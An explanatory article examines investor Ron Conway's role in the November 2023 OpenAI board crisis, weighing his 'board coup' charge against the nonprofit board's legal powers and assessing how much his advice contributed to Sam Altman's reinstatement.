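# Ron Conway and the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

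## OpenAI's nonprofit board and Ron Conway before the crisis

Ron Conway is an American investor who has backed technology startups since the early 1990s, usually with small amounts of money early in a company's life. On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Conway publicly called the firing a "board coup" that night and advised Altman over the following days, until Altman got his job back.

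A coup is a seizure of power by people with no right to it, so whether the word fits depends on what OpenAI's directors had the right to do. The arrangement that gave them their powers was odd enough that one of the company's biggest early investors admits he overlooked it.

### A charity in charge of a company

Elon Musk, Altman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and nine others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders. Its certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware, committed it to developing and distributing AI technology that would "benefit the public", according to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, an essay on a Columbia law blog. The directors therefore had a legal duty, known as a fiduciary duty, to serve the charity and its purpose. They owed no such duty to people who later invested in the business.

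By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and that they would need billions of dollars to keep up. *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026) gives the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla's account that Musk had pledged $1 billion and then balked, insisting on control. Altman looked for other backers, and Khosla became one of them.

OpenAI's solution was to create a company controlled by the nonprofit. It announced the company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019 and called it a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees became limited partners, which gave them a financial interest but no role in management. The nonprofit managed the company as general partner. Each investor agreed in advance to a cap on returns, and any profit above the cap went to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment.

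Lazarus reports that Khosla invested $50 million for 5% of OpenAI. With returns capped at 100 times the investment, he could take out at most $5 billion. By November 2023 investors were ready to value OpenAI at $86 billion, which would make an undiluted 5% stake worth about $4.3 billion. That was still below the limit, so the cap would not yet have reduced a 2019 investor's return.

OpenAI had every investor and employee sign an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter, a statement of its mission and principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The company put this warning in a big purple box at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

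This information was hardly hidden, but putting it in a purple box did not ensure that people would think about it. Fortune (2023) reports that Khosla told The Information he had made a mistake, because his firm had invested without discussing or considering that the nonprofit board really oversaw the company.

### Six directors and their powers

The board had eight members when OpenAI announced the new company in 2019, and three of them worked there. It later grew to nine, but departures in 2023 cut it to six. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder whose charitable foundation was among the first investors, was on the 2019 board but had left by November 2023, as had Holden Karnofsky and Shivon Zilis. Altman and some of his fellow directors clashed over who should fill the three empty seats, according to *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times report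 reprinted in the Star-Advertiser.

Three of the remaining six had founded OpenAI and worked there:

- Sam Altman, chief executive
- Greg Brockman, president
- Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist

The other three were independent, meaning that they had no job at the company:

- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and an adjunct scientist at the Rand Corporation
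- Helen Toner, who worked on strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University

Toner also belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a grave risk. All three independent directors worried that AI could become more intelligent than humans, which is unsurprising because their job was to guard a mission about that possibility.

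The six directors could dismiss the chief executive. *Non-profit motives*, an article from November 2023, explains that the bylaws also let a majority of directors add or remove board members. The board was also responsible for deciding whether and when OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that the project aimed to create. The article concludes that the board was "answerable only to itself".

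State attorneys general supervise charities, and those of California and Delaware had oversight of OpenAI's nonprofit. Not For Private Gain, a later letter to both officials opposing OpenAI's plans to restructure, stated that each had authority over the nonprofit board's decisions. But attorneys general act slowly and from a distance, and no one who worked at OpenAI or funded it could overrule the directors.

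The board had six directors, so removing Altman by an ordinary majority vote required four. The three independents needed one of the three founders to join them, and Sutskever did.

Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat and no vote. It got a nonvoting observer's seat only with the settlement that ended the crisis. Khosla Ventures, the other investors and the employees had no vote either. At a normal startup, the largest investors sit on the board, and a chief executive who keeps them happy is fairly safe. At OpenAI, directors with no money in the company could vote out the chief executive even if everyone with a financial stake fully supported them.

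OpenAI's 2019 announcement is the fullest public description of the rules, though the company reserved the right to change the details over time. The most important rule, that the nonprofit controlled the for-profit, did not change before the crisis. *Our structure*, which dates from after a restructuring in 2025, still says that the nonprofit has always governed and controlled the for-profit. Everyone involved in November 2023, including those who hated this arrangement, took the nonprofit's control for granted.

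### The share sale led by Thrive

OpenAI paid its employees partly in equity, which is hard to sell because a private company's shares don't trade on a stock exchange. Private companies sometimes address this with a tender offer, in which an outside investor offers to buy existing shares at a set price and employees choose whether to sell. The money goes to the sellers, not the company.

In November 2023 OpenAI was close to completing such a sale. Josh Kushner's venture firm, Thrive Capital, was to lead it at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. At that valuation a 0.01% stake was worth $8.6 million, and many employees stood to collect millions.

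Until the deal closed, though, the buyers could walk away. The price depended on their belief that OpenAI would keep growing under its current management, so the staff stood to lose money if anything weakened that belief before the deal closed. OpenAI had about 770 employees at the time. Those who held equity and planned to sell had a reason to want the turmoil over quickly and the old management back, whatever they thought of Altman. Loyalty and fear for the company's future were reasons to want the same outcome, so we cannot infer any one person's motive from the money alone.

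Most of the directors who voted to oust Altman were independent and had no financial interest in OpenAI's for-profit entities, according to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*. The people who designed the structure had wanted this. The independent directors would therefore lose no money if the sale fell through, while hundreds of employees would.

The deal survived. Fortune reported on 4 December 2023 that it was still in the works, and Fortune (2024) reported the following April that OpenAI had allowed some employees to sell at the $86 billion valuation.

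### Conway's career and method

Before he became an investor, Conway worked in marketing at National Semiconductor in the 1970s and later ran the hardware company Altos Computer Systems. He began investing in startups in the early 1990s and focused on internet companies well before most investors did. *Our Founder's Story*, a page published by his own firm, SV Angel, credits him with helping to arrange Google's Series A, its first large round of venture funding, alongside the investor Ram Shriram.

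Conway and David Lee founded SV Angel in San Francisco in 2009. A traditional venture capitalist picks ten or twenty companies a year, buys a sizeable share of each and often takes a board seat. SV Angel, by contrast, may back more than a hundred companies in a year, with an average seed cheque of $100,000, according to Massinvestor's *SV Angel*. A more recent profile, F4 Fund's *SV Angel*, puts the usual seed cheque at around $200,000 and the number of companies backed over three decades at more than 800. They include Google, Twitter, Airbnb, Stripe and Pinterest.

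With stakes this small, Conway has no formal power over the companies he backs, and he does not want any. His firm does not lead funding rounds, and it stays off boards so that it can "align with a founder's best interest". He offers the companies his contacts. a16z's *Ron Conway Explained* describes a startup that was about to lose a contract with a large American telecom company and, with it, any reasonable hope of covering its costs. The managers had already appealed to the president of the customer's division and used up their venture capital contacts. Then a colleague thought of Conway, who had a small investment in the startup and whom the writer had never met.

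On SV Angel's history page, Conway describes his style as "hyper-engaged, founder-focused, and community-oriented". Silicon Valley investors commonly market themselves this way, but Conway had some record of siding with founders against his own peers. In September 2010, after a private meeting of prominent angel investors became a scandal, he wrote a letter that condemned the group and presented SV Angel as a friend of entrepreneurs, even though his partner Lee had attended the meeting.

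Conway's reaction was easy to predict, though that doesn't show he was right about OpenAI. He had built a firm on the idea that investors should stay off boards and support founders, and OpenAI's board had removed a founder.

He also had more political reach than most investors of his kind. SV Angel helped to launch sf.citi, an organisation meant to give San Francisco's technology companies influence in the city's civic life. *Corporate mercenary is a bipartisan profession* (Legum and Crosby, 2026) describes him as a major Democratic donor in its account of an AI policy project that his firm had just started under Jay Carney, a former White House press secretary, and that Kamala Harris had praised. When Altman rang in 2023 to tell him about the firing, Conway was having lunch with Nancy Pelosi, the San Francisco congresswoman and former Speaker of the House.

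### Conway's ties to Altman and to OpenAI

Altman was president of Y Combinator before he became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. The programme gives startups a small investment and extensive advice in return for a share of the company. Conway's firm had invested in some of its best-known graduates, including Airbnb, Stripe and Reddit. Brian Chesky of Airbnb, who later worked with Conway on Altman's behalf, met Altman through the programme in 2009.

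Conway and Altman moved in overlapping circles, but there are few documented instances of them working together. The clearest dated example is a modest one from August 2020, when both invested in ANA Therapeutics' $5 million seed round. NFX's *Investing Profile* lists them among nine co-investors. The Star-Advertiser's report calls Conway "a Silicon Valley investor and friend", and the phone call on the day of the firing is stronger evidence of the friendship than their shared investments.

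"Investor" is Conway's profession, but a reader could easily take the word to mean that he had invested in OpenAI. No source establishes whether Conway or SV Angel held OpenAI shares in November 2023.

There is some evidence that SV Angel held OpenAI shares at some point. F4 Fund lists OpenAI in SV Angel's portfolio, but the entry gives no purchase date, and F4 Fund last updated its research in November 2026, three years after the crisis. In 2019 OpenAI named Hoffman's foundation and Khosla Ventures as investors "among others", so Conway may have been an investor too, but OpenAI did not name him. SV Angel had money to buy shares both before and after the firing. It raised its first fund for later-stage companies, worth $269.4 million, in 2022, and Dakota (2025) reports a second one of $330 million in January 2025. If the second fund bought the shares, Conway had none to protect when he took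 Altman's side.

The size of any stake is just as uncertain. If SV Angel had joined the first round with a typical seed cheque of $200,000, the cap would have limited its return to $20 million, compared with a possible $5 billion for Khosla. A purchase by the 2022 fund could have been much larger. SV Angel's portfolio, which is undated, also includes OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and Mistral, so even a confirmed stake would not show that Conway's fortunes depended on OpenAI alone.

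## The firing and Conway's charge of a "board coup"

Four of OpenAI's six directors voted, one by one, to remove Sam Altman during a 15-minute video call on the afternoon of Thursday 16 November 2023. They were Sutskever and the three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. The other two, Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chair, took no part.

At about noon the next day Altman joined a video call from a hotel in Las Vegas, where he had gone for a Formula One race. He expected to meet Sutskever alone, but the three independent directors were there too. When they told him he was fired, he asked, "How can I help?", according to the Star-Advertiser. He promised to support an interim chief executive, but kept that promise for only a few hours.

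OpenAI (2023) then announced that Altman would leave his job and the board, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would run the company for the time being. The directors wrote that after "a deliberative review process" they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered their work. They gave no example. They added that Brockman would step down as chairman but keep his job at the company, though he resigned within hours.

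The announcement was strange because it accused Altman of something close to lying without saying what about. On a call with about 15 OpenAI executives that afternoon, the directors accused Altman of lying to them but gave no details, citing legal constraints. OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised them to limit what they said publicly. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, phoned D'Angelo to ask whether Altman had done anything nefarious. D'Angelo said no and kept to generalities.

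### What the directors had against Altman

Most of what we know about their reasons comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission and went to trial in 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but by then three of the four directors had testified about the firing.

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause". Ortutay and O'Brien report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026) that she described a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. One of her examples was the launch of ChatGPT, which the board learned about from social media, according to the Daily Journal. McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and said the board was hearing that others at the company had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty, according to The Mendocino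 Voice (2026).

In his October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever said that the independent directors had asked him for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. He sent them a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent a similar memo about Brockman. He thought the right response was to fire Altman and had been considering it for at least a year, but he saw no chance until several directors left and most of the remaining board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At trial he said he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

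The memo was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever believed what she told him without checking it. For example, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about a safety review for the model GPT-4 Turbo, but he never asked Kwon. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether the model had gone through the review, Sutskever said he didn't know. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he didn't know whether they had. He told the lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

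Murati later stood by the substance of her complaints, testifying that Altman told one person one thing and the next person "completely the opposite", and that he was at times deceptive with her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). This helps the directors' case less than it might seem to, because the four people who made similar complaints about Altman did not all reach their views separately. Sutskever had relied on Murati, and the independent directors had relied partly on Sutskever.

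The directors had some evidence of their own. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, for delaying a product release and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Altman objected. He then called other directors and told them that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to people who knew of the conversations. When the directors asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson said that Altman remembered the conversations very differently. Sutskever himself thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and he had at one point supported removing Toner.

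Altman denies the general charge. He told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* reports that OpenAI's later board took his side when Toner and McCauley repeated their accusations in The Economist. It seems likely that Altman told different people different things and that the directors had good reason to distrust him. It is harder to say whether he meant to deceive them, and they fired him without asking for his side.

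### Conway's post

Almost none of this was public when Ron Conway posted on X late that Friday. He called the firing "a Board coup" and wrote that there had been nothing like it since Apple's board "pushed out Steve Jobs" in 1985. He also called it "shocking" and "irresponsible", and said it did not do right by "Sam & Greg or all the builders in OpenAI" ("builders" is a flattering Silicon Valley term for people who make products). *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023) and Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* give the same text of the post.

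Conway was not the first to use the word "coup". During the directors' call with the executives that afternoon, one employee shouted, "This is a coup." McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees and saying, "There's been an evil coup." Altman had also called Conway that day, so Conway may have picked up the word from him, but there is no proof.

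Conway later complained to the Washington Post of mistreatment "by a rogue board of directors". The word "rogue" had been in use since at least the Saturday, when the headline *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) used it to describe Brockman's complaint.

Conway's post did not mention the only reason the directors had given publicly for the firing, Altman's lack of candour. He may have known no more than anyone else, since Altman was telling friends that he didn't understand the decision either. If so, Conway could be shocked by the firing, but he didn't know enough to call it irresponsible.

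### Did the board exceed its powers?

The board had the legal power to fire Altman, despite Conway's charge of a "board coup". Altman conceded this on a podcast in 2024, saying that "the board had the legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice it didn't quite work". According to OpenAI's summary, a later review by the law firm WilmerHale also found that the firing was within the board's "broad discretion".

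David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Musk's case that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a charity board's most important responsibilities. He said it is appropriate for directors to dismiss a chief executive who they conclude is not advancing the mission. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, so his criticisms of OpenAI deserve some caution, but this point is close to a standard description of a board's role.

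Conway was therefore wrong in the strict sense of "coup". But people in business often use "boardroom coup" to mean a surprise removal, and in that looser sense the word fits fairly well. Sutskever waited until he could expect a majority on the board, and he sent his memo as a disappearing email. The directors kept the board's chairman out of the discussions and had a replacement ready before Altman knew he had been fired.

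OpenAI employees asked Sutskever about the word "coup". He said he could understand why they chose it, but he disagreed: "This was the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit." When someone asked whether backroom removals were a good way to govern such an important company, he agreed that there was "a not ideal element to it".

The looser sense of "coup" is too broad, because it covers almost any ouster the speaker dislikes. In his lawsuit, Musk applied the word to Altman's return, not to the firing. He alleged that Microsoft had helped to engineer a coup in 2023 and to seize OpenAI's board, Luciano-Adams reports.

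"Rogue" has a similar problem. By design, the directors answered to no one at the company or among its investors, but the word suggests that they had escaped someone's control.

### Secrecy before the vote and silence after it

The directors acted quickly and secretly because they feared that Altman would turn his network against them if he heard about the plan. Sutskever said in his deposition that Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". Their fear was reasonable. The directors believed that Altman had just tried to get one of them removed by misreporting what another had said, and a day after the firing more than two dozen of his supporters were at his house, lobbying for his return.

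That justifies secrecy up to noon on Friday, but it doesn't explain why the directors said so little afterwards, when Altman already knew and the staff were demanding reasons. Lawyers normally advise caution, but by following that advice so closely, the directors were asking employees, many of whom hardly knew them, to accept the loss of their chief executive on trust. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey, attributes the outcome to the board's failure to persuade executives and employees that Altman, whom it had come to distrust, should go.

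Instead of either telling Altman in advance or firing him unheard, the directors could have suspended him, asked him and the colleagues Sutskever had named about the accusations, and decided a few weeks later. They would have lost the advantage of a finished decision, and Altman would certainly have used the time to fight, but they would also have learned which of Murati's stories were accurate.

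Sutskever's view is that the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. He had spent a year gathering evidence, but the board spent very little time testing it. He also badly misjudged his colleagues at OpenAI, whom he had expected not to "feel strongly either way" about the firing. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a commentary on the firing, concludes that the board "botched its role badly" but defends the idea that somebody had to fill that role. Conway's "irresponsible" fairly describes how the board carried out the firing, but it is much less convincing as a description of the decision to fire Altman.

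### To whom did the board owe fairness?

Conway thought the board had wronged Altman, Brockman and the builders. But the directors' legal duty was to the charity's purpose, and the executives argued with them about this on the Friday afternoon. Kwon accused the board of violating its fiduciary duty, saying, "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." Toner replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission".

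Toner's answer is defensible as a statement about a charity, though many people found it outrageous. A charity set up to make AI benefit humanity could in principle serve that purpose better by closing a business than by keeping it open. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Sutskever said in his deposition that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

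Even so, the directors had practical reasons to treat people fairly. OpenAI could not pursue its mission without researchers, who can easily find work elsewhere if they think their employer behaves arbitrarily. Conway therefore had a point about the builders, but it concerned good management, not any right they had to keep Altman.

Brockman has a stronger personal grievance than Altman. The directors made a vague accusation against Altman, but they removed Brockman as chairman without giving a public reason and worded the announcement as though he were stepping down.

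### The comparison with Apple

In 1985 John Sculley was Apple's president and chief executive. Jobs was chairman of the board and ran the division that made the Macintosh computer. Lichtenberg and Ivanova are wrong to write that Jobs was running Apple as "co-CEO" with Sculley. After poor sales, Jobs and Sculley fell out and took their dispute to the directors, who backed Sculley. Jobs lost his division at the end of May, stayed on as chairman for a few months with nothing to manage, and resigned in September to start another computer company, NeXT.

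So Apple's board supported its chief executive against a founder, after hearing both of them, rather than firing him. Altman got no such hearing, which supports Conway's complaint about fairness. The rest of the comparison does little for him, because Apple's directors had every right to do what they did, and so his own example was not a seizure of power either. There were also plenty of examples after 1985. Twitter, one of Conway's investments, replaced its co-founder Jack Dorsey as chief executive in 2008.

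The two boards also answered to different people. Apple's directors answered to shareholders, who could replace them if the company did badly, so they had good reason to judge Jobs by sales. OpenAI's directors ran a charity and were supposed to ask whether the business was serving the charity's purpose. A chief executive can be very good at growing a company while withholding information from its board, so OpenAI's boom in November 2023 was not enough to make the firing absurd, though many of Altman's defenders thought it was. Conway's comparison only works if OpenAI was a company like Apple, and neither his post nor his "rogue board" remark mentions the charity or its mission.

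## Conway and the campaign to reinstate Altman

When Conway posted about a coup, he was already advising Altman. Altman had called him that Friday, during the lunch with Pelosi, and Chesky got in touch shortly after the news broke. By then someone had texted "Sam is out" to a WhatsApp group of more than 100 chief executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, and everyone wanted to know what Altman had done. Altman told Chesky he was as unsure as they were. Before anyone could campaign for his return, Altman had to decide whether he wanted to come back.

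### Friday 17 November: a new company or a fight

Altman's first idea was to start another AI company, he told Bloomberg Businessweek in an interview summarised in *Sam Altman says Airbnb’s CEO and a ‘legendary’ VC saved OpenAI* (Rogelberg, 2025). He planned to pitch it to investors with Brockman, but Conway and Chesky helped talk him out of it. Chesky said Altman should fight back "at least a little more" before giving up on OpenAI. The Star-Advertiser gives only the gist of Conway's advice, that Altman should reconsider.

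This was sensible advice, because a new company would have had to hire researchers, find computing power and train models before it had anything to sell, while OpenAI already had ChatGPT and Microsoft's $13 billion commitment. Altman's position was also stronger than it looked. That afternoon, OpenAI's executives had told the directors that they would all quit unless the directors resigned by night, so Altman would have their support in the fight Conway was urging.

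The new company remained an option, however. Altman and Brockman spent Friday night planning it and discussing which former colleagues to include, and by Saturday they were pitching it to investors, according to press reports collected in Oreskovic's *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (2023). Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, which introduces a long interview with him, describes a backup company called "Phoenix" that took shape at Altman's house on Saturday morning. Conway and Chesky seem to have persuaded Altman to treat the startup as a fallback. It was also useful as a threat, because the directors could see that he had somewhere to take OpenAI's staff.

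### Did Altman accept his dismissal at first?

Accounts differ on how much persuading Altman needed in the first hours after his firing. The Star-Advertiser reports that he promised to support an interim chief executive but changed his mind within hours. He considered launching a startup, then decided to win OpenAI back after Chesky and Conway spoke to him.

In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger Zvi describes Altman's own story in much the same way. In that story, Altman was going to accept the firing until other people fought back and changed his mind. Zvi thinks a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gives a different account. They write that Altman flew home to San Francisco on the day of the firing and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". Altman recalled telling people there to "chill", but added that his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day.

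These accounts conflict less than Zvi suggests. Altman was still in Las Vegas when Chesky reached him. He could have accepted the decision at noon, considered a startup in the afternoon and been running a government-in-exile by night. McCauley's testimony is harder to reconcile with the account of a reluctant Altman, because she said directors heard reports that he and Brockman were calling employees about an "evil coup". If they made those calls on Friday afternoon, Altman was fighting the decision before his advisers had done much to persuade him.

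"Accept" is also ambiguous here, since Altman may have been willing to give up his job but not to leave OpenAI in peace. A startup staffed with his former colleagues would have hurt the company badly, and was hardly what the directors meant when they asked him to support his replacement. In all of these accounts, he had stopped supporting his replacement by Friday night.

If Conway and Chesky had to talk Altman into fighting, he looks less hungry for power, which is convenient for him because his mentor, Paul Graham, has said that he likes power. But he also looks easily led, so asking which story suits him doesn't help much to settle the matter. My best reading of the evidence is that he wavered for a few hours, and that Conway and Chesky influenced what he fought for more than whether he fought.

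### Saturday and Sunday: the board holds out

Just before 8 a.m. on Saturday, 20 hours after the board fired Altman, directors D'Angelo and McCauley phoned him and asked him to help stabilise the company. Customers were considering other suppliers, and Google was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers. Altman could tell from the call how badly things were going for the directors.

Altman's supporters set up their laptops in his kitchen and living room. Murati, whom the board had named interim chief executive about a day earlier, joined them and told the board that she could no longer serve in the role. The New Yorker reported that Conway, Chesky and Chris Lehane, a political consultant who later joined OpenAI, took part by video and phone.

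Investors also put pressure on the board. Vinod Khosla wrote on X that his firm wanted Altman back at OpenAI but "will back him in whatever he does next". This was awkward for the directors because one of OpenAI's own investors was offering to fund a competitor. According to Oreskovic, Forbes reported that a group of investors planned to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing resources. The lawsuits were the weaker threat, since every investor had signed an agreement that put OpenAI's mission ahead of their returns. But OpenAI could not train or run its models without computing power. The Forbes report relied on anonymous sources and described a plan, so it doesn't establish that Microsoft made the threat.

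OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees that the board had fired Altman over a breakdown in communication, not over "malfeasance" or financial, safety or security practices. That made it much easier to support Altman in public, since supporters no longer had to worry that a crime would come to light. Nadella had by then reached a similar view and committed Microsoft's support to Altman. On Saturday he also suggested that Altman could come and work for Microsoft.

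The directors were willing to discuss Altman's return, but they wanted new board members who could control him. Both sides quickly agreed on Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, but on little else. On one tense call, the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. He answered, "I can't change my personality," according to people on the call who spoke to Farrow and Marantz.

Altman's side set deadlines for the board. The Verge reported that the board had agreed in principle to resign, then wavered and missed a 5 p.m. Saturday deadline. The Star-Advertiser describes another ultimatum, which expired at 10 a.m. on Sunday, after which everyone would supposedly leave. Both deadlines passed, and OpenAI still had about 770 employees on Monday.

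Altman went to the office on Sunday expecting to hear his return announced. Instead the two sides spent the day arguing about who should join the board, whether he should be on it and whether a law firm should review his leadership. That evening the directors told Murati that they were appointing Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch who wanted AI development to go slowly, as interim chief executive. Altman left in disbelief and told Chesky and others that he was going to Microsoft.

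After two days of lobbying by Altman's friends, investors and executives, the board had not given in. Conway's advice had kept Altman focused on OpenAI, but on Sunday night it seemed to have failed.

### Microsoft's offer and the staff letter

Just before midnight on Sunday, Nadella announced on X that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new lab, and he invited other OpenAI employees to join them. By Monday morning, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might follow Altman there unless all the directors resigned. They also demanded that Altman and Brockman be reinstated.

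Employees had threatened to leave before, but they had nowhere to go together. A researcher who resigned on Saturday would have been relying on a startup that did not exist. Nadella's offer made the threat believable because Microsoft had money and computers and was offering to take everyone. OpenAI could have carried on under Shear if Altman and Brockman had left for Microsoft alone, but losing the staff as well would have endangered the company.

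The employees also had their share sale to consider. A bibliography on the crisis kept by the writer Gwern lists a headline from the time that described the $86 billion deal as in jeopardy. Staff who hoped to sell already had a reason to want Altman back, so Thrive did not need to lobby the directors to influence events.

The sale makes the letter harder to interpret. Employees who moved to Microsoft would have left behind a collapsing company and lost the chance to sell their OpenAI shares at that price, unless Microsoft made up the loss. But signing carried little risk, and nobody would have to leave if the threat worked. The more than 700 signatures therefore don't mean that as many people would have left. Still, the directors couldn't find out how many were bluffing without risking the whole company.

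The pressure on individual directors was often personal. On Sunday night Brockman's wife, Anna, tearfully begged Sutskever at the office to reconsider. He refused, but by morning he had signed the letter and written on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." At 4:30 a.m. on Monday a frightened employee woke D'Angelo to say that the company would collapse unless he resigned within half an hour. Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

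Sutskever's change of sides mattered because he had supplied the fourth vote to fire Altman and much of the written case against him. The three remaining directors now had to defend a decision that its best-informed supporter had disowned.

Chesky was a friend of Shear, who might have been expected to stand in Altman's way, and helped broker conversations between Shear, Altman and the company. This is the clearest example of an outside adviser using a personal connection to move the talks along, but the Star-Advertiser's account of the crisis does not mention Conway between his advice on Friday and a text he sent in December.

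### The settlement

D'Angelo and Altman spoke directly on Tuesday 21 November. D'Angelo proposed Larry Summers, the former Treasury secretary, as a director, and Altman liked the idea. Summers's arrival helped to persuade him to drop his demand for a board seat and accept an investigation. By late that evening in San Francisco, when it was already 22 November on the East Coast, they had a deal:

- Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director.
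- Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo formed the new board.
- Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.
- An independent investigation would examine Altman's leadership and dismissal.
- Microsoft would eventually get its nonvoting observer.

Brockman also returned as president. Altman had won the main point, but the directors did not concede everything. The staff letter had demanded that every director resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman had wanted a board seat but did not get one until 2024. California Insider reports that at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Altman agreed that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. The directors used their legal powers until the end, although by Monday they had very little choice about how to use them.

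An exhibit from the same trial shows that Altman exchanged texts about the new board on 21 November with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Brad Smith. On Sunday, 19 November, Altman's side had suggested Diane Greene, who once ran Google's cloud business. Scott called her a "strong, strong no", according to GeekWire, and Nadella testified that he objected because of her ties to a competitor.

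Smith thought Summers was smart but "too risky". Altman wrote of the arrangement, "it's bullshit but i want to save this," then asked the Microsoft executives whether they could accept it. Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night.

Musk's lawyers presented these texts, in which Conway took no part, as evidence that Microsoft had influence over a charity's board without a formal role on it. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Both points are fair. Summers joined despite Smith's doubts, so Microsoft did not get everything it wanted, but Altman clearly felt that he needed its consent.

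Conway remained involved after the deal to reinstate Altman. In December 2023 Altman and some of his advisers were still angry and wanted his name cleared. Conway texted him, "Do u have a plan B to stop the postulation about u being fired". He added that the speculation was "not healthy and its not true!!!" Altman replied that the new directors "really want silence", but that he thought it important to address the matter soon.

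In the exchange, Conway was still looking after Altman's interests and reputation, as he had since the first day. Altman had his job back, but the board was about to have his conduct investigated and did not want him arguing his case in public. Conway could only urge him to find a way round the problem.

### How much difference did Conway make?

In *Reflections*, a January 2025 post on his personal blog, Altman wrote that Conway and Chesky had stood out from everyone else who helped him. He was "reasonably confident" that OpenAI would have fallen apart without them. He wrote that they worked around the clock, used their "vast networks", and "stopped me from making several mistakes and made none themselves".

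Altman received the advice, so he knows things about it that reporters don't. But in his tribute he does not name the mistakes or say whom Conway called, and he admits that the two men probably did many things he never heard about. He was also writing to thank friends, and people doing that don't usually work out how much each one contributed. Rogelberg calls Conway one of the "power brokers between Altman and OpenAI" but gives no example of this, and Conway's spokesperson did not respond to her request for comment.

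The order of events suggests other causes for the board's reversal. Conway, Chesky, Khosla and OpenAI's senior executives had supported Altman since Friday, but the board still appointed Shear on Sunday evening. Over the next two days, Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff, nearly all of them threatened to accept, and Sutskever switched sides. The board then agreed to bring Altman back. These developments explain its reversal much better than the advice Altman had been getting all along, though the earlier campaign may have contributed.

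Conway could not have applied that kind of pressure himself, either. He had no vote at OpenAI, did not employ its researchers, and could not offer 770 people jobs and computers. He might have used his contacts to encourage investors or executives to speak up, as he had done for other startups, but Khosla and Nadella had billions of dollars at stake, which gave them reason to act without a call from him. Altman was also a formidable campaigner himself. One technology executive told Farrow and Marantz that watching him outmanoeuvre people during the crisis was like watching "an A.G.I. breaking out of the box".

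I would take seriously a more modest version of Altman's claim, that the staff and Microsoft gave him power but he still had to decide how to use it. They would have followed him out of OpenAI as readily as they demanded his return. He considered a new company on Friday, heard Nadella's proposal on Saturday and said on Sunday that he was going to Microsoft. If he had stuck to any of these plans, the loyalty that saved his job could have emptied OpenAI. An adviser who kept telling him to go back could therefore have made a great difference to the company, even with no influence over its board.

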